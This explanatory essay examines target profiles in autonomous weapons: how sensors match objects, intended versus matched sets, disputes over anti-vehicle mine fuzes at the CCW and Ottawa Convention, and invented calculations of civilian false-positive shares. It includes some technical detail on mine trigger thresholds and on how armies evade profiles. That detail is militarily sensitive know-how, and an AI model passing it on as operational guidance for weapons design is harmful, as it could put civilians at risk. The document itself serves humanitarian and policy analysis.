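# Target profiles in autonomous weapons and human control over what they strike

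## What a target profile is

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The commander or operator who activates it (the user) decides where and for how long it will operate, but not which specific object it hits. The weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to a target profile, which is the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. A landmine's profile is very crude and consists of a weight pressing on a plate. A missile-defence gun's is more elaborate and may combine a radar signature with a speed and a direction of travel. Either weapon will strike anything that meets its conditions, including things the user never meant to hit.

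Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued these discussions in Geneva. Much of the argument there concerns human control. A user who cannot choose the specific object to be struck can still choose the kind of object, the area and the duration. How much control these choices give depends heavily on what else in the area would match the target profile and whether the user could have known about it.

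### Which weapons count

The US military's definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is close to the one above. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that it depends mainly on what the human operator does, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, takes the same view. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, covers several kinds of weapons that don't need artificial intelligence to qualify as autonomous weapons: mines, sensor-fuzed anti-armour munitions, close-in defence guns, the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target.

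Some governments wanted a much narrower category. France and Germany told the other states in 2018 that the subject was fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. Germany later described the systems it had in mind as ones that weigh up a changing situation without reference to pre-defined goals. Switzerland argued instead that a weapon could have a simple, unintelligent design and still be highly autonomous in the functions that matter.

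The GGE has since moved towards the broader view. Its Chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the Group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. Shortly before the adoption, the Chair told a United Nations session that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Under this reading, a system still counts if people set a category of targets and the system chooses which objects in that category to strike. The case is different if the attackers themselves have picked out a specific group, such as one particular enemy formation. So a government cannot exclude a weapon from the characterization merely by pointing out that a human wrote its target profile.

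### Sensor, analysis, force

Richard Moyes's *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for the British organisation Article 36, gives the fullest general account of how these weapons work. Moyes describes a process they all share. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and a machine analyses the data and checks them against the profile. If the data match, and any other conditions in the system allow it, the weapon applies force at that time and place. No person assesses the data between the sensing and the use of force.

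One example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into a designated area without prior intelligence on a radar's location. It orbits and searches for radar emissions (the sensor step), compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures (analysis), and dives on a confirmed match (force). If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off.

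Before any of this happens, people have judged that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set the confidence level required for a match. But nobody has examined the particular emitter that the Harpy dives on.

The process runs inside what Moyes calls an envelope of time and space, which can differ from the weapon's physical reach. A munition might fly a long way but search for targets only over the last part of its flight. The three steps can also be split between machines, with the sensor on one platform and the warhead on another.

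Most familiar weapons work differently. When a crew fires an artillery shell or drops an ordinary bomb, they direct it to a place where someone has judged the target to be at that time. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". The weapon needs no description of its target, which could be a bridge or a patch of woodland, as long as someone can locate it. The intelligence may be faulty, the shell may land wide, and a computer may do the aiming, but a person has still decided where and when force should fall.

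With an autonomous weapon, in contrast, the user describes "what" to strike, and the weapon determines when and where. Moyes credits the distinction partly to remarks by the researcher Heather Roff at a 2016 meeting of experts.

Some guided missiles fall in between. An operator selects one particular radar signal, and the missile homes in on its source. The operator has chosen the object, or at least its trace on a sensor, but not the exact point or moment of impact. Moyes puts these missiles in a separate category. The ICRC likewise leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in navigating, or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

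Armed forces want weapons of the "what" kind because these weapons can strike an object whose position nobody knows, or one that has yet to enter the area. They can react faster than a person and keep watch for longer. In some cases they can hit more precisely, or with less explosive, than a weapon aimed at a location. All of these advantages depend on using the profile in place of a person looking at the target.

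This also distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, the computer tools that analyse information and recommend targets to a human. Such a tool may sift images with something very like a target profile, but a person must still choose to act on its recommendation. Sari treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition for this reason, and the ICRC puts decision-support tools outside the scope of its paper. The distinction is perhaps less clear in practice, because an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds may not exercise much judgement. But that operator still had a specific object to consider before the strike, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not.

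### The profile and what it captures

A machine cannot work with the human idea of a tank or an enemy soldier, so designers have to translate the idea into a target profile, which is something the weapon's sensors can measure. The Article 36 podcast *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) describes two layers of simplification. The human concept is reduced to a pattern of data, and the weapon then compares patterns from the real world with that pattern. The sensors limit what the pattern can contain. For example, a weapon with only a pressure sensor can represent things only by their pressure.

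The anti-personnel landmine is the easiest example to follow. A common design uses no software. The sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the profile is a weight of more than about 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine may work the same way with a threshold of around 150 kilograms, in which case the two differ mainly in that threshold and the size of the charge.

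Other weapons measure other things:

- Some sensor-fuzed munitions, such as the SMArt 155 and BONUS artillery rounds, look for a combination of heat and shape that their designers associate with armoured fighting vehicles.
- Certain torpedoes respond to an acoustic signature, the pattern of sound that a type of ship gives off. In principle a profile of this kind could be narrow enough to pick out individual enemy ships.
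- Missile-defence systems use radar signatures, and can add the requirement that the object be moving at a certain speed in a certain direction.

The *intended target set* is the objects the user means the weapon to strike. The *matched set* is every object in the area of use that would satisfy the profile, whether or not the user means to strike it. For an anti-personnel mine, the intended target set is enemy soldiers, but the matched set is anyone and anything nearby that weighs enough, including civilians, cattle and cars. Article 36 draws the two sets as overlapping circles and notes that the weapon responds in the same way to everything in the matched set. A match with an object outside the intended target set is a false positive.

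The matched set depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the profile. The same 10-kilogram threshold has a small matched set inside a fenced and guarded strip and a large one on a village path. The set can also include people or objects that those who chose the profile did not expect. In 2001, researchers running tests at Loughborough University for the charity Landmine Action found that a skipping child could easily press down with more than 150 kilograms, enough to set off a common anti-vehicle mine whose threshold on paper excludes pedestrians.

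Narrowing a target profile can reduce unintended matches, but a very narrow profile may fail to recognise a real target whose signature differs slightly, and it suits fewer missions. A broader profile matches more of the intended targets but also more of everything else, so its user has to control the surroundings more strictly. How to measure these unintended matches and when a profile counts as broad need separate treatment.

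The term is fairly recent in diplomacy. Article 36 used "proxy data" in its earlier papers to mean much the same thing. In March 2019 the United Kingdom told the GGE that one possible constraint on a machine was to limit its "target sets or profiles", and by June the phrase "target profiles" had appeared in the Chair's draft conclusions. The arms trade was using it as well. A July 2019 report on a remote weapon station for the US Army described a component that searched the field of view for known target profiles. In a paper that August, Moyes complained that delegates had adopted the term without discussing it in depth. The ICRC has since included it in its definition, under which an autonomous weapon applies force in response to sensor information and on the basis of a "generalized target profile". "Generalized" means that the profile describes a type of thing without specifying the individual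 object.

### The simple case: close-in defence guns

Warships have carried autonomous weapons for decades. The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are radar-directed guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and they fit the definition above in their automatic modes. Kayser and Pletsch's *Increasing complexity* (2023), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why such systems have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones. First, the gun's position is static, so its user knows roughly where any force will fall. Second, the user is beside the gun and can notice a change in the surroundings and switch it off. Third, the profile is fixed and simple, a projectile in the sky, so it is easier to understand what might set the gun off.

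A ship's gun moves with the ship, so "static" is a loose description. Here it means that the gun covers only the space around its own operator.

A simple target profile does not by itself make a weapon acceptable. An anti-personnel mine never moves and has about the simplest profile there is, yet most states have banned it. After its user leaves, the mine stays active for months or years on ground that civilians may cross, and its profile does not distinguish them from soldiers. Phalanx, by contrast, has an operator beside it and faces a sky that usually contains few things resembling an incoming missile. But civilian aircraft can also fall within a missile-defence system's profile, and such systems have fired on them, as Minor and colleagues note.

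For a long time, most autonomous weapons were more like Phalanx than the Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most systems able to engage targets on their own were defensive. People supervised these defensive systems and intended them to fire autonomously only when a human would have too little time to respond. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type the survey identified.

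The ICRC's more recent account of military practice is similar. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Such targets are military objectives by nature, unlike a hotel or a truck, which becomes a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location. But the ICRC also sees armed forces widening both the types of target and the situations of use, and this trend makes the design of profiles a political question.

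### The legal vocabulary

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on people and not on machines. Four of its rules come up constantly in arguments over target profiles. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify their targets, to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. *Weapon review* is a state's duty to determine, before it adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The rule is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol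 to the Geneva Conventions, which gave Moyes's organisation its name.)

*Meaningful human control* is a policy term and does not come from any of these treaties. It broadly means enough control for people to foresee, judge, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force, though states disagree about what is enough. Kayser and Pletsch say a user should have a functional understanding of the weapon, an understanding of the context, and the ability to limit what the weapon does. They compare functional understanding to driving, where a driver needs to know what the car will do when someone presses the pedal, but not how a combustion engine works. The user of an autonomous weapon similarly needs to know what will trigger it in the place where it is about to operate.

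## Broad profiles and the gap between intended and matched objects

A target profile is broad in a given area if many of the objects there that match it lie outside the intended target set. The definition includes the area because the set of matching objects depends on it. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes anything with the heat output of a vehicle engine, and a commander who wants to use it against enemy armoured vehicles. In a stretch of desert that holds only an armoured column, nearly every match is an intended target, so the profile is not broad there. In a town where taxis and delivery vans on the same streets also match, the same weapon with the same settings could cause a great deal of civilian harm.

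Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen's 2010 commentary on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Article 36 quotes, applies this reasoning to weapons in service. An attack with SMArt 155 or BONUS artillery rounds is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where military and civilian vehicles are mixed. Minor and colleagues describe a target profile as a bundle of assumptions about the outside world. The engine-heat profile depends on the assumption that hot engines in the area belong to the enemy, which is reasonable only in some places and can stop being true. If civilian vehicles drive into the area that a loitering munition is searching, the profile becomes broader even though the weapon has not changed.

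Saying that a profile matches "many" unintended objects can mean that their number is large or that they make up a large share of all matches. The number indicates how many civilians are exposed. The share matters more for predicting a single strike, since it gives the chance that the strike will hit something the user did not mean to hit.

A profile can also produce false negatives, which are real targets that the weapon will pass over. In Article 36's diagram of overlapping circles, they are the part of the intended target set outside the profile's circle.

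Anti-personnel mines commonly have a trigger threshold of 10 kilograms, and anti-vehicle mines one of 150 kilograms. Article 36 draws the anti-vehicle mine's target profile as the smaller circle of the two, because far fewer things press down with more than 150 kilograms. The higher threshold excludes most people on foot, but it does not separate an army lorry from a bus or a tractor. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) calls weight a very poor proxy for military status. On a road that carries only farm traffic, every vehicle that sets off the anti-vehicle mine would be civilian, so even the smaller profile can be broad.

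### A correct match with the wrong object

Breadth is a different problem from inaccuracy, because a weapon with a broad profile can read its surroundings correctly, hit what it aims at, and still strike something it was not meant to strike. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) contains an example from a meeting the ICRC hosted in Geneva that March, where experts reviewed the mines' fuzes one type at a time. A magnetic fuze responds to the metal in a vehicle that passes over it, and it would almost certainly fire under an ordinary civilian car, a plough or a tractor. If it fires under a tractor, the fuze has measured the metal correctly and the mine has exploded exactly where its designers wanted it to.

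The term "false positive" can mislead here, because in everyday use it suggests that a test gave the wrong answer. The tractor does match the profile as far as the sensor can measure, and is a false positive only because the user did not intend to strike it.

In a policy note from November 2019, Article 36 separates uncertainty about where and when force will fall from uncertainty about what will trigger it. More precise guidance reduces the risk that a munition lands beside the object it has matched, but does not change which objects match. A better sensor helps only if it can measure a property that differs between intended and unintended objects.

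Testing can also hide the problem. Article 36 imagines developers who test the engine-heat weapon only on certain armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets armoured vehicles. Their results might be accurate, but they would show only how often the weapon recognises its intended targets, not what else sets it off. The real situation may be similar. In 2012 Article 36 complained that nobody had made clear to what extent the heat signatures of civilian vehicles might trigger SMArt 155, BONUS or the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Without that information, a commander who knows what such a munition is for still can't say how broad its profile is over a particular town.

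### How civilian numbers change the result

A small calculation with invented figures illustrates the dependence on place. It assumes that the weapon is equally likely to strike any object that matches its target profile.

Suppose an area holds 20 military vehicles, all of them intended targets, and 300 civilian vehicles. A broad profile matches 95% of the military vehicles and 60% of the civilian ones. That makes 19 military and 180 civilian matches, so about 90% of the matches are civilian. A narrow profile matches 80% of the military vehicles and 0.5% of the civilian ones. That makes 16 military matches and, on average, 1.5 civilian matches, so about 9% of the matches are civilian. The narrow profile misses three more military vehicles than the broad one but matches nearly 180 fewer civilian vehicles.

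If the narrow profile is used in a place with the same 20 military vehicles and 3,000 civilian ones, it matches 15 civilian vehicles. About 48% of its matches are then civilian, even though the weapon tells the two kinds of vehicle apart exactly as well as before.

| Profile | Civilian vehicles in the area | Military matches | Civilian matches | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2 | 19 | 1.2 | 6% |
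| Broad | 300 | 19 | 180 | 90% |
| Narrow | 300 | 16 | 1.5 | 9% |
| Narrow | 3,000 | 16 | 15 | 48% |

The broad profile performs very badly in the busier area, but in the row with only two civilian vehicles it produces a lower civilian share than the narrow profile does among 300.

In general, if an area holds *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, and the profile matches a fraction *h* of the military vehicles and *f* of the civilian ones, the civilian share of matches is

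*fC* / (*hM* + *fC*).

Most of the change in the share comes from the term *fC*. If the number of civilian vehicles rises tenfold, *f* has to fall to a tenth of its value to keep the share the same. In the busiest area above, holding the share at 9% would require a profile that matched only one civilian vehicle in 2,000. That rate would be hard even to verify, because testers would have to run the weapon against about 6,000 representative civilian vehicles without a single match to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher.

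High accuracy figures therefore mean little without a description of the place where the weapon is used. In a 2003 working paper that Article 36 cites, Russia told other states that modern anti-vehicle mine fuzes could classify an object with a probability above 0.95. If that meant recognising 95% of military vehicles and mistaking 5% of civilian ones for military, then in the area with 300 civilian vehicles the fuze would match 19 of the 20 military vehicles and 15 of the civilian ones, so about 44% of its matches would be civilian.

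The assumption of equal likelihood is the weakest part of the example, because real weapons often strike the first match they find. Civilian traffic tends to be on the roads with its engines running, while military vehicles may be under cover with their engines cold, so the true civilian share could be higher than calculated. It could also be much lower if the user sends the weapon towards a known military column. The example also counts vehicles, not people, so a bus counts the same as an empty van. It includes only one target type, and activating more would add their unintended matches to the total.

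These mismatches are a military problem as well as a humanitarian one. Article 36 notes that, for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. In the area with 3,000 civilian vehicles, the narrow profile would waste nearly half of the munitions.

### Repeated strikes

The chance of hitting at least one unintended object grows with the number of strikes. If each strike independently has a probability *p* of hitting an unintended object, the chance of at least one such hit in *n* strikes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the narrow profile among 300 civilian vehicles, *p* is about 8.6%, so five strikes give roughly a 36% chance of at least one unintended hit. Among 3,000 civilian vehicles, the chance over five strikes is about 96%.

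Independence is a strong assumption, since errors often share a cause. One popular model of civilian lorry might have the same heat pattern as a military one, so a weapon that strikes one lorry of that model is likely to strike more. In the extreme case, where either all five strikes go wrong or none do, the chance of any unintended hit stays at about 9%, but every such incident involves five unintended hits. Linked errors therefore make incidents rarer but much worse, while the average number of unintended hits is the same as with independent errors, at a little over 0.4.

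Article 36 argues more generally that the difference between what people intend and what a weapon does is more likely to matter as the weapon meets more objects over a longer time. A commander might accept a 9% risk for one strike against an important target, but that is therefore a poor guide to whether to release a weapon that can strike twenty times.

### What a narrow profile costs

Armed forces have several reasons not to make every profile as narrow as possible. A narrow profile suits fewer missions and misses more real targets. In the example, it misses four of the 20 military vehicles, while the broad profile misses one. An enemy who learns what a narrow profile requires may also be able to avoid matching it.

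Some of the Geneva experts strongly recommended that no anti-vehicle mine should go off at a pressure below 150 kilograms. Others objected, according to the ICRC, that armies would respond by building vehicles that pressed more lightly on the ground, making the mines useless. Reconnaissance vehicles can already spread their weight so well on soft ground that they sometimes exert less pressure than a person, and a Rhodesian vehicle called the Pookie had a ground-bearing pressure of only 2.5 kilograms. The reply was that armies were unlikely to rebuild an entire military transport fleet to get under a mine's threshold. One calculation took a dispatch rider on a motorbike as the lightest military target and put the combined weight of rider, equipment and machine at 175 to 225 kilograms. If that is right, a 150-kilogram threshold would exclude very few real targets.

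The light reconnaissance vehicle is a harder case, however, because if some vehicles press down less than some people, no weight threshold can completely separate the two. Raising the threshold to exclude more people would also exclude more vehicles.

Designers can escape this only by measuring something else as well. Tracked vehicles press lightly over a large area, while a foot presses on a small one. One existing mine uses this difference, with a hydraulic fuze that needs 150 to 200 kilograms spread across a 300-millimetre section. Other mines combine acoustic, seismic, magnetic or infrared sensors. The experts agreed that these combinations discriminate much better but are usually very expensive. The trade-off between false positives and false negatives holds for a given set of sensors, but an army that can afford a better set can often reduce both.

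Not every fuze can be improved this way. A tilt rod is a mast that sets off the mine when something pushes it over. Any part of a vehicle's width can trigger it, whereas a pressure plate needs a wheel or track to pass directly over it, and it still works in snow and ice that cause trouble for batteries. But a push of 1.5 to 21 kilograms, depending on the model, sets it off, and the experts found it difficult to imagine a tilt rod that would do its military job without a person being able to trigger it. Anti-handling devices, which detonate a mine when someone tries to remove it, presented the same problem. They have to be sensitive to prevent clearance, and several experts doubted that a device could distinguish a deliberate attempt from an accidental knock.

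Armies sometimes have their own reasons to want a narrower profile. A magnetic fuze with a low threshold would fire while a tank was driving past the mine instead of over it, with little or no effect on the tank. Manufacturers also do not want an expensive mine to be wasted on a passer-by carrying a few metal objects. Military interest therefore gives designers a strong reason to exclude pedestrians, which also protects civilians, but less reason to exclude a tractor that has about as much metal as a small military vehicle.

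### The dispute over mine fuzes

States argued over the breadth of target profiles, though not in those terms, long before the debate on autonomous weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, prohibits anti-personnel mines but not most anti-vehicle mines. Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Yet some anti-vehicle mines go off under a load of 10, 25 or 50 kilograms, so a person who steps on one can set it off even though it is meant for vehicles.

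The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a table of state positions, lists 22 states that considered such mines to be covered by the treaty and six that disagreed or wanted to deal with the matter elsewhere. France argued that a weapon is defined by its design, and that defining it by its effects would conflict with international law. The United Kingdom accepted that a mine is banned if it is designed even partly for a person to set it off. But it denied that "designed to" means "capable of", because people can detonate almost any munition in rare circumstances. It also said that nobody had produced evidence that these fuses caused a significant humanitarian problem.

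Norway cited the drafting history in reply. The earlier Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the negotiators of the 1997 treaty left out "primarily" to cover more mines. The ICRC (2003) concluded that the definition depends on how a mine functions, whatever its label or its designer's intent. It rejected critics' claim that this was a definition by effects, since a mine functions as it does because of how people designed it. New Zealand worried that the narrower reading would let a state lay extremely sensitive mines and defend them by saying they were meant for vehicles.

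The British objection has some merit. Nearly every profile will eventually match something unintended, so a ban on every mine that a person could conceivably set off would ban far too much. A workable rule needs a threshold for unintended matches, and states and organisations have proposed several. Zambia's legislation treats any mine that goes off under less than 150 kilograms as an anti-personnel mine, and the ICRC's *The practical implementation of Article 2* (2009) uses the test of whether a person is *likely* to detonate the mine.

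Anti-handling devices caused a separate argument because Article 2 exempts vehicle mines from the ban if such a device is the only reason they might count as anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) recalls that campaigners at the 1997 negotiations called the exemption "the major weakness in the treaty". Austria, Brazil and the ICRC later interpreted it as protecting only devices that respond to deliberate tampering, so that a mine that explodes when someone brushes against it remains banned.

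States changed their practice more than their legal arguments. Landmine Monitor (2005) listed Denmark, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom as the only parties that publicly denied that the treaty applied to anti-vehicle mines at all. By that November, Germany was writing that mines a person could set off accidentally were prohibited. Slovakia had modified or removed its own stocks. Even the United Kingdom told other states that tilt rods, tripwires and breakwires were unacceptable ways of detonating anti-tank mines.

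Germany also led the technical work on fuzes under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2003 paper, *Sensitive Fuses for Anti-Vehicle Mines*, drew on data from 19 states and advised against breakwires, tripwires and tilt rods altogether. For pressure fuzes, it suggested a minimum force of 1,500 to 1,800 newtons (roughly the weight of 153 to 183 kilograms). It recommended combining infrared, seismic and acoustic sensors with other sensors. These recommendations are in effect limits on target profiles, and they support Article 36's argument that governments already know how to regulate weapons by what sets them off.

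But they regulate only part of the problem. The German paper classed magnetic sensors as "reasonably risk-free", while the same table noted a continuous high level of risk to civilian vehicles. The paper's aim was to stop vehicle mines from killing people on foot, and magnetic fuzes do that well. States put years of work into distinguishing people from vehicles and comparatively little into distinguishing civilian vehicles from military ones, which is the distinction that matters for most of the anti-armour weapons discussed above. To protect civilian vehicles, states relied mainly on keeping civilians away, by fencing and monitoring some minefields or limiting how long the mines stay active.

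Article 36 saw a dangerous precedent in this. If states accept mines in places where civilians still travel, provided the expected harm is proportionate, the same reasoning could permit armed machines that move through an area and strike military and civilian vehicles at random, as long as someone judged the deployment as a whole proportionate. The argument extrapolates from mines and does not describe any state's declared policy. Such a deployment would require a change from mines, which strike only traffic that reaches them, to mobile weapons that can search for vehicles.

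The fuze standards never became binding because states did not adopt the draft agreement that contained them. A group of 15 to 20 states had agreed on a common analysis of sensitive fuzes, and according to the ICRC (2008) nobody contested that part of the draft. Australia and ten other states, in their *Declaración sobre las minas antivehículo* (2006), regretted that the treaty's Review Conference had failed to reach consensus on a protocol. In November 2025 Germany (2025) was still encouraging further consultations on anti-vehicle mines, by then partly because people were increasingly using them in improvised bombs.

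## Several target types active at once

The calculations above are for a weapon with one target type, but many weapons can recognise several. Their software compares each detection with a library of stored signatures, and each entry is in effect a separate target profile. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target recognition software has used this kind of matching since the 1970s. If several objects match, preset rules rank them.

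Early autonomous weapons could often detect only one type of object, such as incoming projectiles. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a survey of ten weapons for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes a growing range of target types and links it to faster processing, neural networks and better sensors.

The number of active entries matters more than the length of the library. If the user picks one entry before launch and only that entry is active, what the weapon will strike is no harder to foresee with a library of a hundred types than with a library of one. Article 36 accepts that users may change profiles between uses, as long as someone has approved each profile for that weapon and the commander understands it.

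An attack's effects are harder to predict when several target types are active on the same mission. Kayser and Pletsch warn that prediction could become impossible if the user does not limit the list of types. They also note that some weapons require the user to set new limits for every mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. Setting the limits each time makes the user think about what the mission needs. With a mode, someone else has already decided which types belong together, and the user may never go through the list.

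### Weapons with one type and weapons with several

The Harpy, with its library of air-defence radars, is the clearest example of a weapon with a single target type. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile also has one target type, armoured vehicles, which it looks for in a search area assigned by its user. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it can reportedly recognise and reject buses, cars and buildings in its radar images.

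The Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy, is the clearest public example of a weapon with a ranked list of targets. It can carry several pre-programmed scenarios, and is supposed to move on to secondary targets if it can't find its priority ones. But its fully autonomous mode seems to be only for missions against air defences, so the secondary targets may be other radars.

Norway's Naval Strike Missile and Joint Strike Missile have a library of ships. Operators use photographs to build silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, and the missile's seeker compares a ship's features with these to determine its class. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero, but this probably depends on how thoroughly the library covers the ships in the area.

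Other weapons can recognise several target types but normally leave the decision to attack to a person. The Mini Harpy, another Israeli loitering munition, combines a radar-emission detector with a camera. A human approves the strike over a video feed, although the company has also advertised a "fully autonomous" option, and Kayser could not establish what this would involve. The Chinese Blowfish, a small uncrewed helicopter, can identify vehicles, drones and people according to its manufacturer, but it also reportedly waits for an operator's approval. A claim that a weapon can recognise several target types is therefore weak evidence that it will attack all of them on its own.

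Much less public information is available about torpedoes. Some use acoustic signatures, so a library of ship sounds would be the natural counterpart to Norway's library of ship images. However, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) identified only a few guided munitions with some autonomy in selecting targets, and all of them were missiles. Better-documented torpedoes home in on a target that a person has already chosen. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, classes Fido, an American acoustic torpedo from the Second World War, among these.

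Armed forces sometimes limit the types of target a system can engage to suit its surroundings. At sea, Phalanx can fire at fast attack craft as well as incoming missiles. Its land-based version, the Centurion, engages only projectiles in the air. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason is that collateral damage and wrongful engagements are more likely on land.

### Adding up the matched sets

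An object belongs to the weapon's matched set if it satisfies any active profile. Activating another target type can add objects to the set but cannot remove any.

In the earlier example of an area with 300 civilian vehicles, a narrow profile matched 16 military vehicles and, on average, 1.5 civilian ones. Suppose this profile describes armoured vehicles, and the user also activates profiles for lorry-mounted rocket launchers and military supply lorries. The figures are invented, and for simplicity no vehicle matches more than one profile.

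| Active profile | Intended matches | Unintended matches | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 16 | 1.5 | 9% |
| Rocket launchers | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| Supply lorries | 4 | 30 | 88% |
| All three | 32 | 37.5 | 54% |

With all three target types active, more than half of the matches are unintended, even though the armoured-vehicle profile works exactly as well as it did alone. The supply-lorry profile produces four fifths of the unintended matches and an eighth of the intended ones. Removing it would lower the unintended share to 21%, while removing either of the other two would raise the share. A user who wants a safer list should therefore look for the profile with the highest share of unintended matches.

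The gap grows over several strikes. Under the same assumptions, four strikes with only the armoured-vehicle profile active have a 30% chance of hitting at least one unintended object. With all three profiles active, the chance is about 96%.

### Which type, and in what order

A user who activates only the armoured-vehicle profile knows that all four strikes will fall on objects that match it. With three types active, the four strikes could all fall on one type, or split two and two, or three and one, and so on. The number of possible mixes of *n* strikes over *k* types is

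(*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*n*! (*k* − 1)!),

which gives 15 for four strikes over three types, and only one if there is a single type. Five types would give 70. If the order of the strikes matters as well, four strikes over three types can happen in 81 ways.

These mixes are not equally likely, but in this example none dominates, so a user could not plan around just a few of them. The most likely mix, with one armoured-vehicle match, one rocket-launcher match and two supply-lorry matches, would occur less than one time in five. In about 6% of cases all four strikes would fall on objects matching the supply-lorry profile, and on average three and a half of those four objects would be civilian.

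The uncertainty matters because the types differ in military value and in what usually surrounds them. Destroying a rocket launcher that is shelling a town might justify a risk that destroying a supply lorry would not, and the lorry is more likely to be on a road among other traffic. Before activating the weapon, the user has to judge whether each possible strike would be acceptable, without knowing which will happen.

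### What the weapon meets first

Priority rules rank the target types, but which type the weapon strikes still depends on what it detects.

Suppose the weapon makes one strike and looks for armoured vehicles first, then rocket launchers, then supply lorries. It has a 70% chance of finding something that matches the first profile. If it fails, it has a 50% chance of finding something that matches the second, and if it fails again it always finds something that matches the third. With the unintended shares in the table, the chance of an unintended hit is

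0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 0.5 × 33% + 0.3 × 0.5 × 88%,

or about 24%. Now the enemy moves its tanks under cover, so that the chance of finding an armoured-vehicle match drops from 70% to 30%. The rules and the profiles are the same, but the chance of an unintended hit rises to 45%. By hiding its tanks, the enemy has pushed the weapon down the list towards the profile that mostly matches civilian lorries.

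Both figures are still below the 54% without ranking. A priority rule helps if the top-ranked types are the ones the weapon distinguishes best. But an army is more likely to rank types by military value, and if it wanted supply lorries most, the same rule would make things worse.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm institute and the ICRC, makes the general point that weapons following fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y" are still hard to predict, because the consequences depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack. Outsiders can seldom check how much this matters for a real weapon, because armed forces tend to classify their priority rules.

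Ranking can also be fairly harmless, as it is in close-in defence guns. Such a gun generally engages the most imminent threat first, and Phalanx selects only from objects that are approaching and would hit the place it protects. The crew doesn't know which missile the gun will engage first, but the order matters little to them.

### Several narrow profiles against one broad one

A longer list of target types is not always less predictable. In the same area, the broad profile described earlier matched 180 civilian vehicles, while the three types here together matched 37.5. If the two weaker profiles were improved to match only 1 and 0.5 civilian vehicles, the whole list would produce 32 intended matches and 3 unintended ones. The unintended share would be 9%, the same as for armoured vehicles alone, but the list would match twice as many intended targets.

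A detailed library can also give the user more choice. If a missile's library separates ships by class, the user may be able to activate only one class, which is impossible with a general warship profile. The number of entries in a library is therefore a poor measure of how predictable a weapon is.

But the advantage depends on every active profile being narrow in the area of use, and it shrinks as the list grows. Suppose a user activates fifty profiles, each matching 0.5% of civilian vehicles. If their errors are independent, a civilian vehicle has a 22% chance of matching at least one profile, so about 67 of the 300 would match. Together, the fifty narrow profiles would behave much like a broad one. If the same few odd-looking vehicles match all fifty, the total could stay near 1.5. Testing each profile separately would not reveal how much the errors overlap, so testers have to run the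 whole list together.

Narrow profiles also don't determine the order of strikes. A list of narrow profiles is more predictable than one broad profile in that fewer unintended objects match it. But it is predictable in the fuller sense only if the user would accept a strike on any of the listed types, in any order, anywhere in the area. This condition is easy to meet when the targets are missiles flying at a ship, and much harder when they are vehicles spread across a populated district.

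### Profiles of what not to strike

Weapons could also use profiles to hold their fire. Article 36 writes the general form as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". A common suggestion is a weapon that deactivates itself if it detects an ambulance near its target. The appeal is that the weapon would check for civilians at the moment of the strike, when its user cannot.

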